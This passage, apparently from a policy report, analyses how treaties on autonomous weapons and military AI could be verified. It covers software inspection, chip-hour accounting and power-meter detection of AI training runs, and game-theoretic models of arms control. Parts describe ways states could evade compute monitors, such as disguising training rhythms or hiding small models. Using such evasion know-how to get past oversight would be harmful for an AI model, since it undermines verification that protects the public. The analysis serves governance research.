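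The closest model for the treaty organisation is probably the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes that body's routine inspections, laboratory samples, and challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects a breach. States may be reluctant to request one over a single drone attack because doing so amounts to accusing another government of cheating. This is another good reason for random selection. The routine work would be heavy, but it has precedent. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

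### Limits on what outsiders can see

Negotiators could also avoid the software problem by limiting other features, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, as Lamberth and Scharre suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely controlled ones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

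Suppose a treaty banned armed drones lighter than 25 kilograms. Each state would declare its drones and their bases, probably with photographs and weights, as European states did for tanks under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Inspectors would visit on a schedule, or when a satellite image didn't match the declaration. They would weigh the drones and check the weapon mounts, and wouldn't need source code. The inspected state would reveal how many drones it has and where it keeps them, which other states can already partly see by satellite.

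A ban that covers remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous ones would be easier to check, but it may be too broad for states to accept. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and that neither is likely to give up its remotely controlled ones for the sake of verification. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, but that it is too late for one. Even a complete ban would leave a gap, because small civilian drones that can lift a good camera could also be used to carry grenades.

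A cap on numbers is realistic for large armed drones, which need runways and hangars. It would be nearly meaningless for small ones, since a state could keep thousands of extra drones in an ordinary warehouse.

Rules about places have a better record. Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, and on military bases in Antarctica, among the successes of preventive arms control. A similar treaty could keep armed uncrewed ships out of a particular strait. Patrols could check compliance, and finding one such ship there would prove a breach, whatever software it was running. On land this would work only for large systems, because a van can carry a load of small drones to a border overnight.

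States could also regulate behaviour that others can observe. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how autonomous ships act near other vessels. Any ship with radar could help to check such a rule, and the autonomous ship's owner would reveal nothing new. But a software update could change the behaviour quickly, and some military AI does nothing that outsiders can observe. Lamberth and Scharre mention nuclear command and control as an example, and software that proposes targets to an officer is another.

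### Inspecting software and hardware

To verify a treaty that bans autonomy itself, inspectors have to look inside the weapon. In 2021 Mittelsteadt proposed opening only part of the software, to make inspection more tolerable for the inspected army. The army and the inspectors would divide a drone's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that any closed zone might contain AI, then open the part that releases the weapon and trace every route by which an order to fire can reach it. The drone passes if every route runs through open zones to a human source, and fails if any route starts in a closed zone.

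A short program called a checkpoint would stand between the zones and pass on only permitted instructions. For instance, it might accept target coordinates from the navigation software but block a command to fire. Inspectors could read this program far more easily than the drone's entire code.

This is a clever idea because inspectors can ignore the neural network and concentrate on what it is connected to, but it is more intrusive than it looks. To confirm that a person gave an order, inspectors would presumably have to trace it back through the radio receiver and decryption software. Armies guard both closely because an enemy could use the details to jam or hijack the drone. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the approach adds cyber risk and that designers didn't build current weapons with such zones in mind. Armies would have to introduce the zones gradually as they replace old weapons.

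Mittelsteadt suggested searching for AI chips as a quick first check, and Kallenborn later proposed the same search. It is more useful for large drones, which probably need such a chip to react fast enough, than for small ones, which may work with an ordinary processor.

Armies can change software after an inspection, so inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one on their next visit. A different hash would show that the army had changed the code, but not whether the change mattered, and armies often update software for innocent reasons. Mittelsteadt also imagined fitting weapons with a device that hashes the code at intervals and broadcasts the result. Another device would detect changes in the pattern of faint radiation that a computer gives off as it runs.

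Lamberth and Scharre see a danger in this kind of continuous monitoring. If an army improved its software just before a conflict, the alert could lead other states to assume that it was breaking the treaty. They suggest instead putting the approved code in hardware that software can't change, such as read-only memory. To cheat, a state would then have to replace a component in each drone. For ten thousand drones that could take weeks or months, which would give the other side some time to notice.

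Part of what Mittelsteadt described is now on sale, though for data centres rather than weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up and can produce a report that lets an outsider confirm the chip's state remotely. The report relies on secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

This technology is much less convincing on a drone. Ansari cites tests that found design flaws and crashes in systems based on TrustZone, which creates a protected area on many small processors. A treaty would also rely on these features against the government that owns the chip and can take it apart in its own laboratory, whereas cloud companies use them to reassure customers who share a data centre. Ansari therefore argues for requiring that tampering leave traces, similar to the standard nuclear inspectors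 apply, rather than requiring chips that nobody can tamper with.

To check rules about what a weapon may recognise, inspectors have to test the neural network itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and jointly control. Applied to a targeting network, the proposal would work roughly as follows. The army would supply the network, with a hash to show that it is the same one the weapons use, and the inspectors would supply secret test images. The computers would run the test and release only the result, so neither side would see what the other supplied.

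That would do much to protect both sides' secrets. But a network with a hidden reaction to a particular marking could still pass the test, and the hash can be trusted only if the drone's processor can. The neutral data centre doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues say it faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort.

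### Monitoring the chips that train large models

Harack and colleagues are far more optimistic about data centres. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the same five years of effort. Their reasons concern how companies make frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Baker and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of specialised chips running for several months. That many chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. The chips also come from few factories. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced-generation chips as of 2023.

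The basic method is to account for how the chips were used. A data centre with N chips has N × T chip-hours available in T hours. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors check enough of the declarations to trust the total. If the unexplained remainder is smaller than a banned training run would need, the operator can't have hidden one there. For example, 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 21 million and a banned run would take 5 million, the remaining 600,000 are far too few for such a run.

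Inspectors could check a declaration by repeating part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method along with simpler measures, such as counting the chips by hand and installing cameras to make sure that none leave the building. The simpler measures need access but no new technology. Most of the other methods in the paper need years of research.

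The data could stay with the operator, as the recordings do in the drone scheme. Cankaya and colleagues specify a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would hold the hashes and could later require the operator to send the underlying data to a secure facility for checking. Splitters in the optical fibre would let each side observe the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other controls. The design assumes that guards monitor the building and that all traffic passes through the device, which is reasonable for a data centre but hardly for a drone in combat. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

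Inspectors could also put a meter on a data centre's power cable to detect AI training. During training, the chips alternate between heavy computing and a pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using only two power readings a second.

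They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one evaded the detector, and its strongest version hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. A state could accept this, but it would need far more of the chips that inspectors are counting.

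These results come from simulated data centres, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1 percent, so testing 500 data centres daily under a treaty would produce a false alarm about every other day. Inspectors would need a quick and polite way to follow these up.

Measurements on real chips exist, but on a much smaller scale. The method in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, using a fast sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. A treaty is unlikely to allow sensors that close to every chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing that a given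 record of power use allows, which is the number needed for the bookkeeping.

None of this helps if the data centre is secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ways to look for one from outside, such as by its heat or power consumption. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips from the factory onwards more reliable. A state might also refuse to let foreigners into the data centres that its armed forces use. For such sites, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and the armed forces could then move to an undisclosed location.

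Under some proposals, a meter built into the chip would count operations directly. According to Ansari, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Ansari rates twenty hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

### Why small models escape

Accounting for chip-hours can reveal the training of a frontier model because that training takes more chip-hours than the accounts leave unexplained. But if a treaty banned a small network that lets a drone recognise vehicles, and training it took 1,000 chip-hours, the 600,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example would be enough to train 600 such networks. The developers probably wouldn't use a monitored data centre anyway, since a few chips in an office would be enough.

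Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't necessarily cover small-scale computing, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Lowering the threshold would mean inspecting ordinary offices and home computers, and the new threshold would still keep becoming outdated. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed for a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. That is about a 4,000-fold reduction over nine years.

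Even a large model becomes hard to control after training. Running it takes much less computing power than training it did, and anyone who obtains a copy can adapt it to a new purpose without repeating the original training. Monitoring the data centre where it was trained can't show whose drones later carry a smaller model derived from it.

Compute monitoring is more relevant to software used at headquarters. Baker and colleagues include a limit on frontier models specialised for military purposes among the rules their methods could help check. Such a limit might restrict the use of weapons data in training. It might cover a large model that plans operations, but not a small one that finds tanks in satellite images.

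For small models, inspectors would mostly depend on whistleblower programmes and interviews. These need little new technology, but they work best when many people know about a violation, and a small project needs only a few. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would still require extensive trials, which a state would find difficult to conceal. That is plausible for a swarm designed to attack warships, but much less so for a cheap drone that its makers can test in a field or in an ongoing war.

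The table matches the main types of rule to the methods that could check them. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and maturity refers to use in a treaty rather than in commercial products.

| Rule | Methods | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must order each attack | Sealed records, with wreckage and witnesses as supporting evidence | Designed, but needs development and testing; weaker for drones that explode | Low until an inquiry, then moderate |
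| No possession of weapons that can attack on their own | Inspection of the weapon-release software, with hashes to detect later changes | Early proposals; few current weapons suit them | High |
| Only certain types of target | Sealed records; secret tests in a neutral data centre | Neither is ready | Moderate if the secrecy holds |
| Limits on the size or number of large armed drones | Declarations, satellites and base inspections | Long in use for other weapons | Low to moderate |
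| Limits on the number of small armed drones | Declarations and base inspections | Available, but unreliable | Moderate to high |
| No deployment in a given area | Satellites and patrols | Long in use for other weapons; poor for small drones | Low |
| Limits on training large military models | Chip tracking, inspections, power meters and checks of declared work | Inspections possible now; the rest needs several years | Moderate |
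| Limits on developing small targeting models | Whistleblowers, intelligence and observation of trials | Available, but unreliable | Low for formal checks; spying is another matter |

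## How the odds of detection affect the decision to join

A government considering a treaty on military AI faces two risks. The other side may cheat without being caught, and the inspectors who could prevent that may learn things that would help their own country win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this transparency-security trade-off and compares the model with arms talks between 1921 and 2003.

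Rivals who build up their forces in step often end up no safer, and both would be better off if they agreed not to spend the money. Coe and Vaynman ask why such agreements are lacking. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like. A full explanation must also show why states so often refuse to do so.

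### The players and their moves

The model has two states, A and B. B may build a new weapon, and A tries to find out whether B is building it. They disagree about how to divide something both want, such as territory or influence, and settle the division again in each period.

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game in conflict.
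2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors.
3. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also ends the game in conflict.
4. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in the weapon. The investment may or may not succeed in that period.
5. The next period begins with a signal to A, which may reveal that B invested. If the weapon is ready, both states know it at once.

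Without a deal, B invests whenever it gets the chance, and A either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. Under a deal, B doesn't invest and A rewards it with a larger share. If A catches B investing, A stops the reward and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal.

In the simplest kind of deal, B admits no inspectors and A relies on national technical means. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal can exist exactly when

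δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.10 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.02 |
| S | Surplus, meaning what the two states save together by keeping the deal | 1 |
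| W | B's payoff once it has the weapon | 14 or 16 |
| V | B's payoff once A has caught and punished it | 8 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It is the chance of getting the weapon, multiplied by how much better off B would be with it than after punishment, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. S is the largest reward A can offer, since A would rather end the deal than give more. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds, because A then knows about the weapon, or if the investment fails and A detects the attempt.

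The payoffs have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter. In the example, the thing in dispute is worth 1 in each period, which makes 1/(1 − δ) = 20 over the whole future. Conflict would leave A with 11 and B with 8, so avoiding it saves 1, and that is S. If the weapon would raise B's payoff to 14, the temptation is

−0.02 + 0.95 × 0.10 × (14 − 8) = 0.55.

The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90τ), where τ is the chance of detecting cheating in each period. It equals the temptation to cheat, 0.55, when τ is about 0.53. If the weapon raises B's payoff to 16, the temptation grows to 0.74, and τ has to be about 0.75. A monitor that detects 60 percent of cheating in each period can therefore support a deal on the weaker weapon but not the stronger one.

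Neither threshold is close to 100 percent. If A detected 53 percent of cheating and B kept trying to build the weaker weapon, B would succeed before A caught it about 17 percent of the time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets an even lower threshold from a related model in which a leading country and a follower agree to pause frontier AI. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. Gan points out that a country that tried anyway would then succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that isn't sure its rival calculates this way will probably want much better odds of detection.

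### When inspectors have to come in

Suppose A's satellites and spies detect 60 percent of cheating, which is too little for A to accept a deal on the stronger weapon. B could make up the shortfall by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, some level of access would always be enough for A to join, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, A would discover any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying a deal.

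Real inspectors learn more than that. Someone who checks a base for one banned weapon also sees its fences, its radar and how many of its aircraft can fly. Let U be A's payoff from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection. The more access B gives, the higher U may be. The condition on detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, still applies, but a deal with inspections must also meet a security requirement:

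1 + δU − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Whether the deal can hold depends on what each state could get by leaving it. State A could use what the inspectors had learned and attack in the next period, which is worth δU. State B could expel the inspectors and start arming openly, which is worth −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V]. The total is the sum of these two values and 1, the value of the current period, which the states have already divided. If the total is more than 20, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal.

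For the stronger weapon, U can rise from 11 to about 11.22 before the deal collapses. Suppose each extra percentage point of detection shifts 0.01 of the conflict payoffs from B to A. Inspectors must then achieve at least 77 percent detection, slightly more than 75 because A's stronger position leaves less to reward B with. B can safely allow up to 82 percent, so the deal works only if inspectors have enough access to detect between 77 and 82 percent.

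If each point shifts 0.02 instead, A needs at least 80 percent and B can safely allow only 71 percent. No level of access satisfies both states, even though a deal would leave both better off than conflict.

### Four sets of talks

The theory predicts that states will agree without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough to detect violations, agree with inspections when inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state is complying, and otherwise fail to agree.

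Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". The Washington and London naval treaties therefore included no inspections. Spies might have missed a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty considered such violations marginal. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories and trained conscripts could switch to war quickly.

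Inspectors had already done this work in defeated Germany, so the great powers knew it was possible. Britain refused to accept inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. This is good evidence for the theory because the same governments treated ships and aircraft differently in the same years.

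The missile talks show how better intelligence can reduce the need for inspections. When the United States proposed its freeze in 1964, it asked for inspections that its own officials privately disliked because they worried about revealing the design of American warheads, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman collect in an appendix. By the time of the SALT I agreement in 1972, American satellites could reliably count Soviet launchers, though not the missiles themselves. The negotiators dropped the inspections and limited launchers instead of missiles. (The appendix mistakenly dates SALT I to 1979.) Vaynman and Volpe explain the same change by distinguishability, and one pair of talks can't show whether distinguishability or better satellites mattered more.

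The INF talks of the 1980s are the test case for inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused because they expected American inspectors to spy. American officials then began to realise that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American weapons plants. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether.

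In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans offered to monitor only one production plant on each side. An X-ray sensor at the gate of the Soviet plant would measure the second stage of each departing missile, which would distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 and reveal little else. Both governments understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations. They kept arguing about secrets after the treaty took effect, when the Soviets complained that the sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

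The trade-off had become milder partly because of the new sensor, and partly because new Soviet political leaders had decided that revealing the same secrets to inspectors would do more to embarrass their generals than to endanger the country. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions there, but the politicians outvoted him.

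In Iraq, the two sides never found an acceptable level of access. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American intelligence could not do this alone, and Iraq kept most of its biological programme secret until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

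Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to these sites to protect its leader's security arrangements. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That goes too far, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials would probably have wanted him removed even after perfect inspections. But the case does show a risk in Baker and colleagues' suggestion that a treaty could define a refusal to hand over evidence as a violation. A state may refuse in order to protect secrets unrelated to the banned weapons.

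The cases are weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they cover account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures spending and is little help in judging how often the trade-off defeated an agreement. Public positions are a poor guide to motives, since American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that Washington would have rejected, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse first. The private British and American documents are much more convincing evidence of motives.

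### Military AI in the model

If a state already owns remotely controlled drones and needs only new software to make them autonomous, λ is high. In the example with the weaker weapon, raising λ from 10 to 15 percent increases the required detection probability from 53 to 86 percent. If λ is above about 17 percent, even certain detection is not enough, because B is too likely to finish before A's next signal arrives.

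Coe and Vaynman assume short periods so that A can react quickly, and A could shorten the periods by checking more often. To react quickly to a change of software, A would need almost continuous monitoring by devices inside the weapons rather than by visiting inspectors.

The required detection rate can also rise after states have signed. Gan calculates the rate needed to deter cheating as ξ/w, where w is the number of months available to respond and ξ measures how tempting cheating is. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In the main example, that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, so the two countries have to buy more than twice as much monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than they gain from the pause.

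The exact date depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism could easily apply to drones, because training a given recognition model takes less computing every year. A treaty that is verifiable when states sign it could become unverifiable a few years later.

Small attack drones resemble civilian products, which makes violations harder to detect without inspectors, so a deal limiting these drones would depend on inspections. Inspections are riskier for the inspected state when the drones share networks with other military systems, because inspectors could learn about those systems too. Coe and Vaynman expect the risk of granting access to depend on which other secrets are close to the weapon being limited. Their example is the nuclear deal with Iran, which gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but didn't provide for monitoring military bases.

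Governments can reveal less to inspectors by keeping inspected systems separate from sensitive ones. Scher and Thiergart, for example, recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. This is easy if the data centre hasn't been built yet, but an army can't separate a drone from its radio network, because the drone needs the network to be useful.

If autonomy gives B only a small military advantage, B has less reason to cheat on a deal. But A also has less reason to fight over the weapon or reward B for giving it up, and may tolerate it instead.

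*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that controlling the development of superintelligence has better prospects. This distinction between broad and narrow rules also matters for weapons. In the model, a cap on large armed drones resembles the naval treaties and might need few or no inspections.

States could also widen a ban until it became easy to check. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have limited mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have had to tell a military lorry from a commercial one, but the economic cost might have been too high. A ban on all small drones would likewise be easier to check, but its economic cost might also be too high.

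### How better analysis can narrow the room for agreement

Armed forces could use AI to check compliance with a treaty, for instance by searching satellite images for violations. If the images come from A's own satellites, better analysis raises τ without requiring anything from B. But if B hands over data under the treaty, A's analysts can use the same software to work out things that B never meant to reveal.

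Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that a host government can control where a human inspector goes and has a fair idea of what the inspector can see, but can't easily judge what another country's secret software will infer from measurements that look harmless. The other country could explain how its software works, but this would expose its own secrets. Vaynman also expects AI to help states hide violations, for example by fooling image-recognition software into taking a tank for a delivery truck. Of the four technologies in the article (small satellites, drones, 3D printing and AI), Vaynman rates only AI's overall effect on agreements as plainly negative.

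*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how this could become a feedback loop. The inspected state fears what analysts will infer, so it provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The monitoring state uses better software to recover some of its lost ability to detect violations. But that software also makes it harder to tell what else the data reveal, so the inspected state assumes the worst and restricts access further. The monitoring state, still in doubt, asks for more. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder to reach. Domestic opponents can speed up the loop by demanding more proof.

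Daley's main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Even summary reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Records from weapons would presumably reveal more, such as how an army finds targets and how quickly it reacts.

In the model, better analysis raises both τ and U for any given level of access. The earlier example allowed a deal when each point of detection shifted 0.01 to A, but not when it shifted 0.02. The effect on a deal therefore depends on whether analysts improve faster at finding violations than at finding everything else. Daley gives plausible reasons to expect that better analysis will hurt a deal, but no measurements, and so shows only that it can. Daley also points out that A can store B's data and analyse them again years later with better software,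 which the model omits. B therefore can't know when it signs how much it will lose by granting access.

### Proof that reveals little else

In an ideal inspection, A would learn only whether B was complying. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile plant came fairly close to this, and nuclear scientists are still refining the idea. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to compare a warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors already trust. Particular materials absorb neutrons at particular energies, called resonances. Related methods record a whole spectrum of energies, and it is difficult to prove that so much data contains no secrets. In the new design, inspectors receive only the neutron counts on and off resonance. It also eliminates the digital recording equipment, so neither side has to worry about what that equipment might be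 doing.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI, the practical tools are still limited. Ansari finds that protected computing on current Nvidia chips suits checks on a single chip better than checks on a full frontier training run. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this doesn't show how a whole treaty system would fare against a hostile state. Daley wants states to aim for "filterability", which would let the inspected state check for itself what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on.

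All these methods work only for narrow questions, such as whether a drone is running approved software. Whether the drone can attack without an order is a broader question, because somebody first has to read and understand its code.

A neutral organisation could review the evidence and report only whether each state is complying. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to trust the organisation to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies. Because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a government has reason to doubt that the organisation would keep spies out.

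### What the model leaves out

In the model, A never accuses B wrongly. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results qualitatively, though a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. In the example, the rate would have to be very low to count as modest. If every alarm ended the deal for good, one false alarm in a hundred periods would raise the required detection probability for the weaker weapon from 53 to 67 percent, and two would raise it to 80 percent. With five, even certain detection would not be enough, because B would expect to lose its reward soon whether it cheated or not.

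Monitoring military AI would produce many false alarms. Software hashes change with every innocent update, and an army jamming the enemy's radios will suspect that any drone that gets through is autonomous. A treaty would need a way to investigate alarms before anybody retaliated, which the model doesn't include.

The model also has only two states. Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both can arm and both can inspect, but the CCW has 128 parties. If inspectors reported to all of them, each state would have to consider which member could use the information to harm it most. The members might also disagree about who should bear the burden of punishing a violator, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter states if no one carries it out.

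The most doubtful assumption for military AI is that each state knows exactly what the other would gain by cheating. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) treats uncertainty about those gains as the main explanation for arms control. The book catalogues about 225 agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are volatile. A change of leader or unrest makes other governments less sure that the country will behave as before.

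When states become less certain whether a rival will cheat, their response depends on what they believed before. States that trusted each other may have relied on an informal understanding, and now they hedge by signing an agreement with light reporting. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement, but now they may risk one. Suppose a government used to see a 90 percent chance that its rival had strong incentives to cheat, and now sees a 60 percent chance. It still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but the chance of a real gain is high enough to risk an agreement, provided that the monitoring is intrusive.

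Vaynman applies this to the INF Treaty, which the earlier model explains by a milder trade-off. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

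The two explanations are compatible. A better sensor reduces the drawbacks of inspections, and new uncertainty about an old enemy makes a government more willing to accept them. Volatility can help explain the timing of agreements, which a fixed trade-off can't. But leaders lose power and crowds protest far more often than rivals sign arms agreements, so volatility can't be the whole explanation either. The INF Treaty is a poor case for separating the two explanations, because the sensor and the new Soviet leadership arrived within a few years of each other. A better test would be a rivalry in which the politics changed while the means of inspection stayed the same.

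Friendly states could already hedge with a military AI treaty based on voluntary reports. But rivals willing to take a risk would want intrusive verification, and the methods for verifying a ban on possessing autonomous weapons aren't ready. A change of government in Washington, Moscow or Beijing might therefore create an opportunity that negotiators couldn't use. For the INF Treaty, technical work on verification began early. In late 1983, after the first round of talks had collapsed and more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory gate.

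## Whether verification is what keeps governments out

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government that can't detect cheating has good reason to stay out of a treaty. If that is why some governments resist rules on autonomous weapons, we would expect them to say so. They have almost never done so since 2024, despite many chances.

### The reasons governments give

The fullest recent set of statements comes from a meeting in Geneva in September 2026, a week after the expert group adopted its report. An automatic transcript from the United Nations shows 26 governments speaking on autonomous weapons. None objected that a treaty would be impossible to verify. Only France used the word, when it listed "verification measures" among the report's contents. France probably meant the testing of weapons, since the chair's summary included no checks by outsiders.

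Governments had sent written views to the UN Secretary-General two years earlier. The summary of those views in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) includes several objections to a binding treaty: existing law is sufficient, states should first agree on how that law applies, and it is unclear how useful a new treaty would be. The summary doesn't include the objection that rivals could cheat undetected. Some governments suggested that a treaty could include regular reporting, a process to monitor implementation, and investigations of suspected violations.

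The table covers the September 2026 statements, the Chinese, Indian and Israeli submissions of 2024, and press accounts of the November 2026 conference.

| Government | Verification | Military need | Existing law | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not raised; suggests voluntary exchanges | Not raised | Wants to clarify it, without binding rules | CCW |
| Russia | Not raised | Yes | Sufficient | CCW only |
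| China | Not raised | Yes | Possibly insufficient | CCW, by consensus |
| India | Not raised; favours confidence-building measures | Yes | Wants to build on it | CCW |
| Israel | Not raised | Yes | Sufficient | CCW |
| Türkiye | Not raised; refuses any duty to share code or data | Wants to protect research and industry | Wants nothing beyond it | CCW, by consensus |
| Ukraine | No statement | No statement | No statement | No statement |
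| Leading treaty supporters | Hardly raised | Not a reason to wait | Insufficient | CCW, if it negotiates |

Russia is the most open about wanting the weapons. It told the September meeting that it saw "big advantages" in them and no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia returned in November to its 2024 working paper, where it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

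In its 2024 submission, Israel called existing law "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of autonomous weapons. It also objected to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities alone, without considering how and where an army means to use it. This is a reasonable legal point, but a treaty that accepted it would be harder to verify, because inspectors can examine a weapon's capabilities much more easily than its owner's plans.

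India's main concerns are that new rules could stigmatise useful technology and that states "inhabit different security realities". It did vote for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in November 2025, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it doesn't accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2024 it doubted whether existing law was adequate and said states should consider a legal instrument, like the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. But it wanted to agree on definitions first, and it warned that blanket bans would undermine legitimate defence. Its 2022 definition of "unacceptable" is very narrow. A weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed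 human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by banning it.

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, opposes any binding treaty. In its 4 September statement, recorded by the United Nations, it also said the report should not affect states' freedom to pursue research, development and industrial activities.

Ukraine didn't speak in September and isn't among the governments whose views appear in the 2024 report. Its production of more than a million drones is probably a better guide to its preferences than any diplomatic statement would have been.

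### The American argument in 2021 and since

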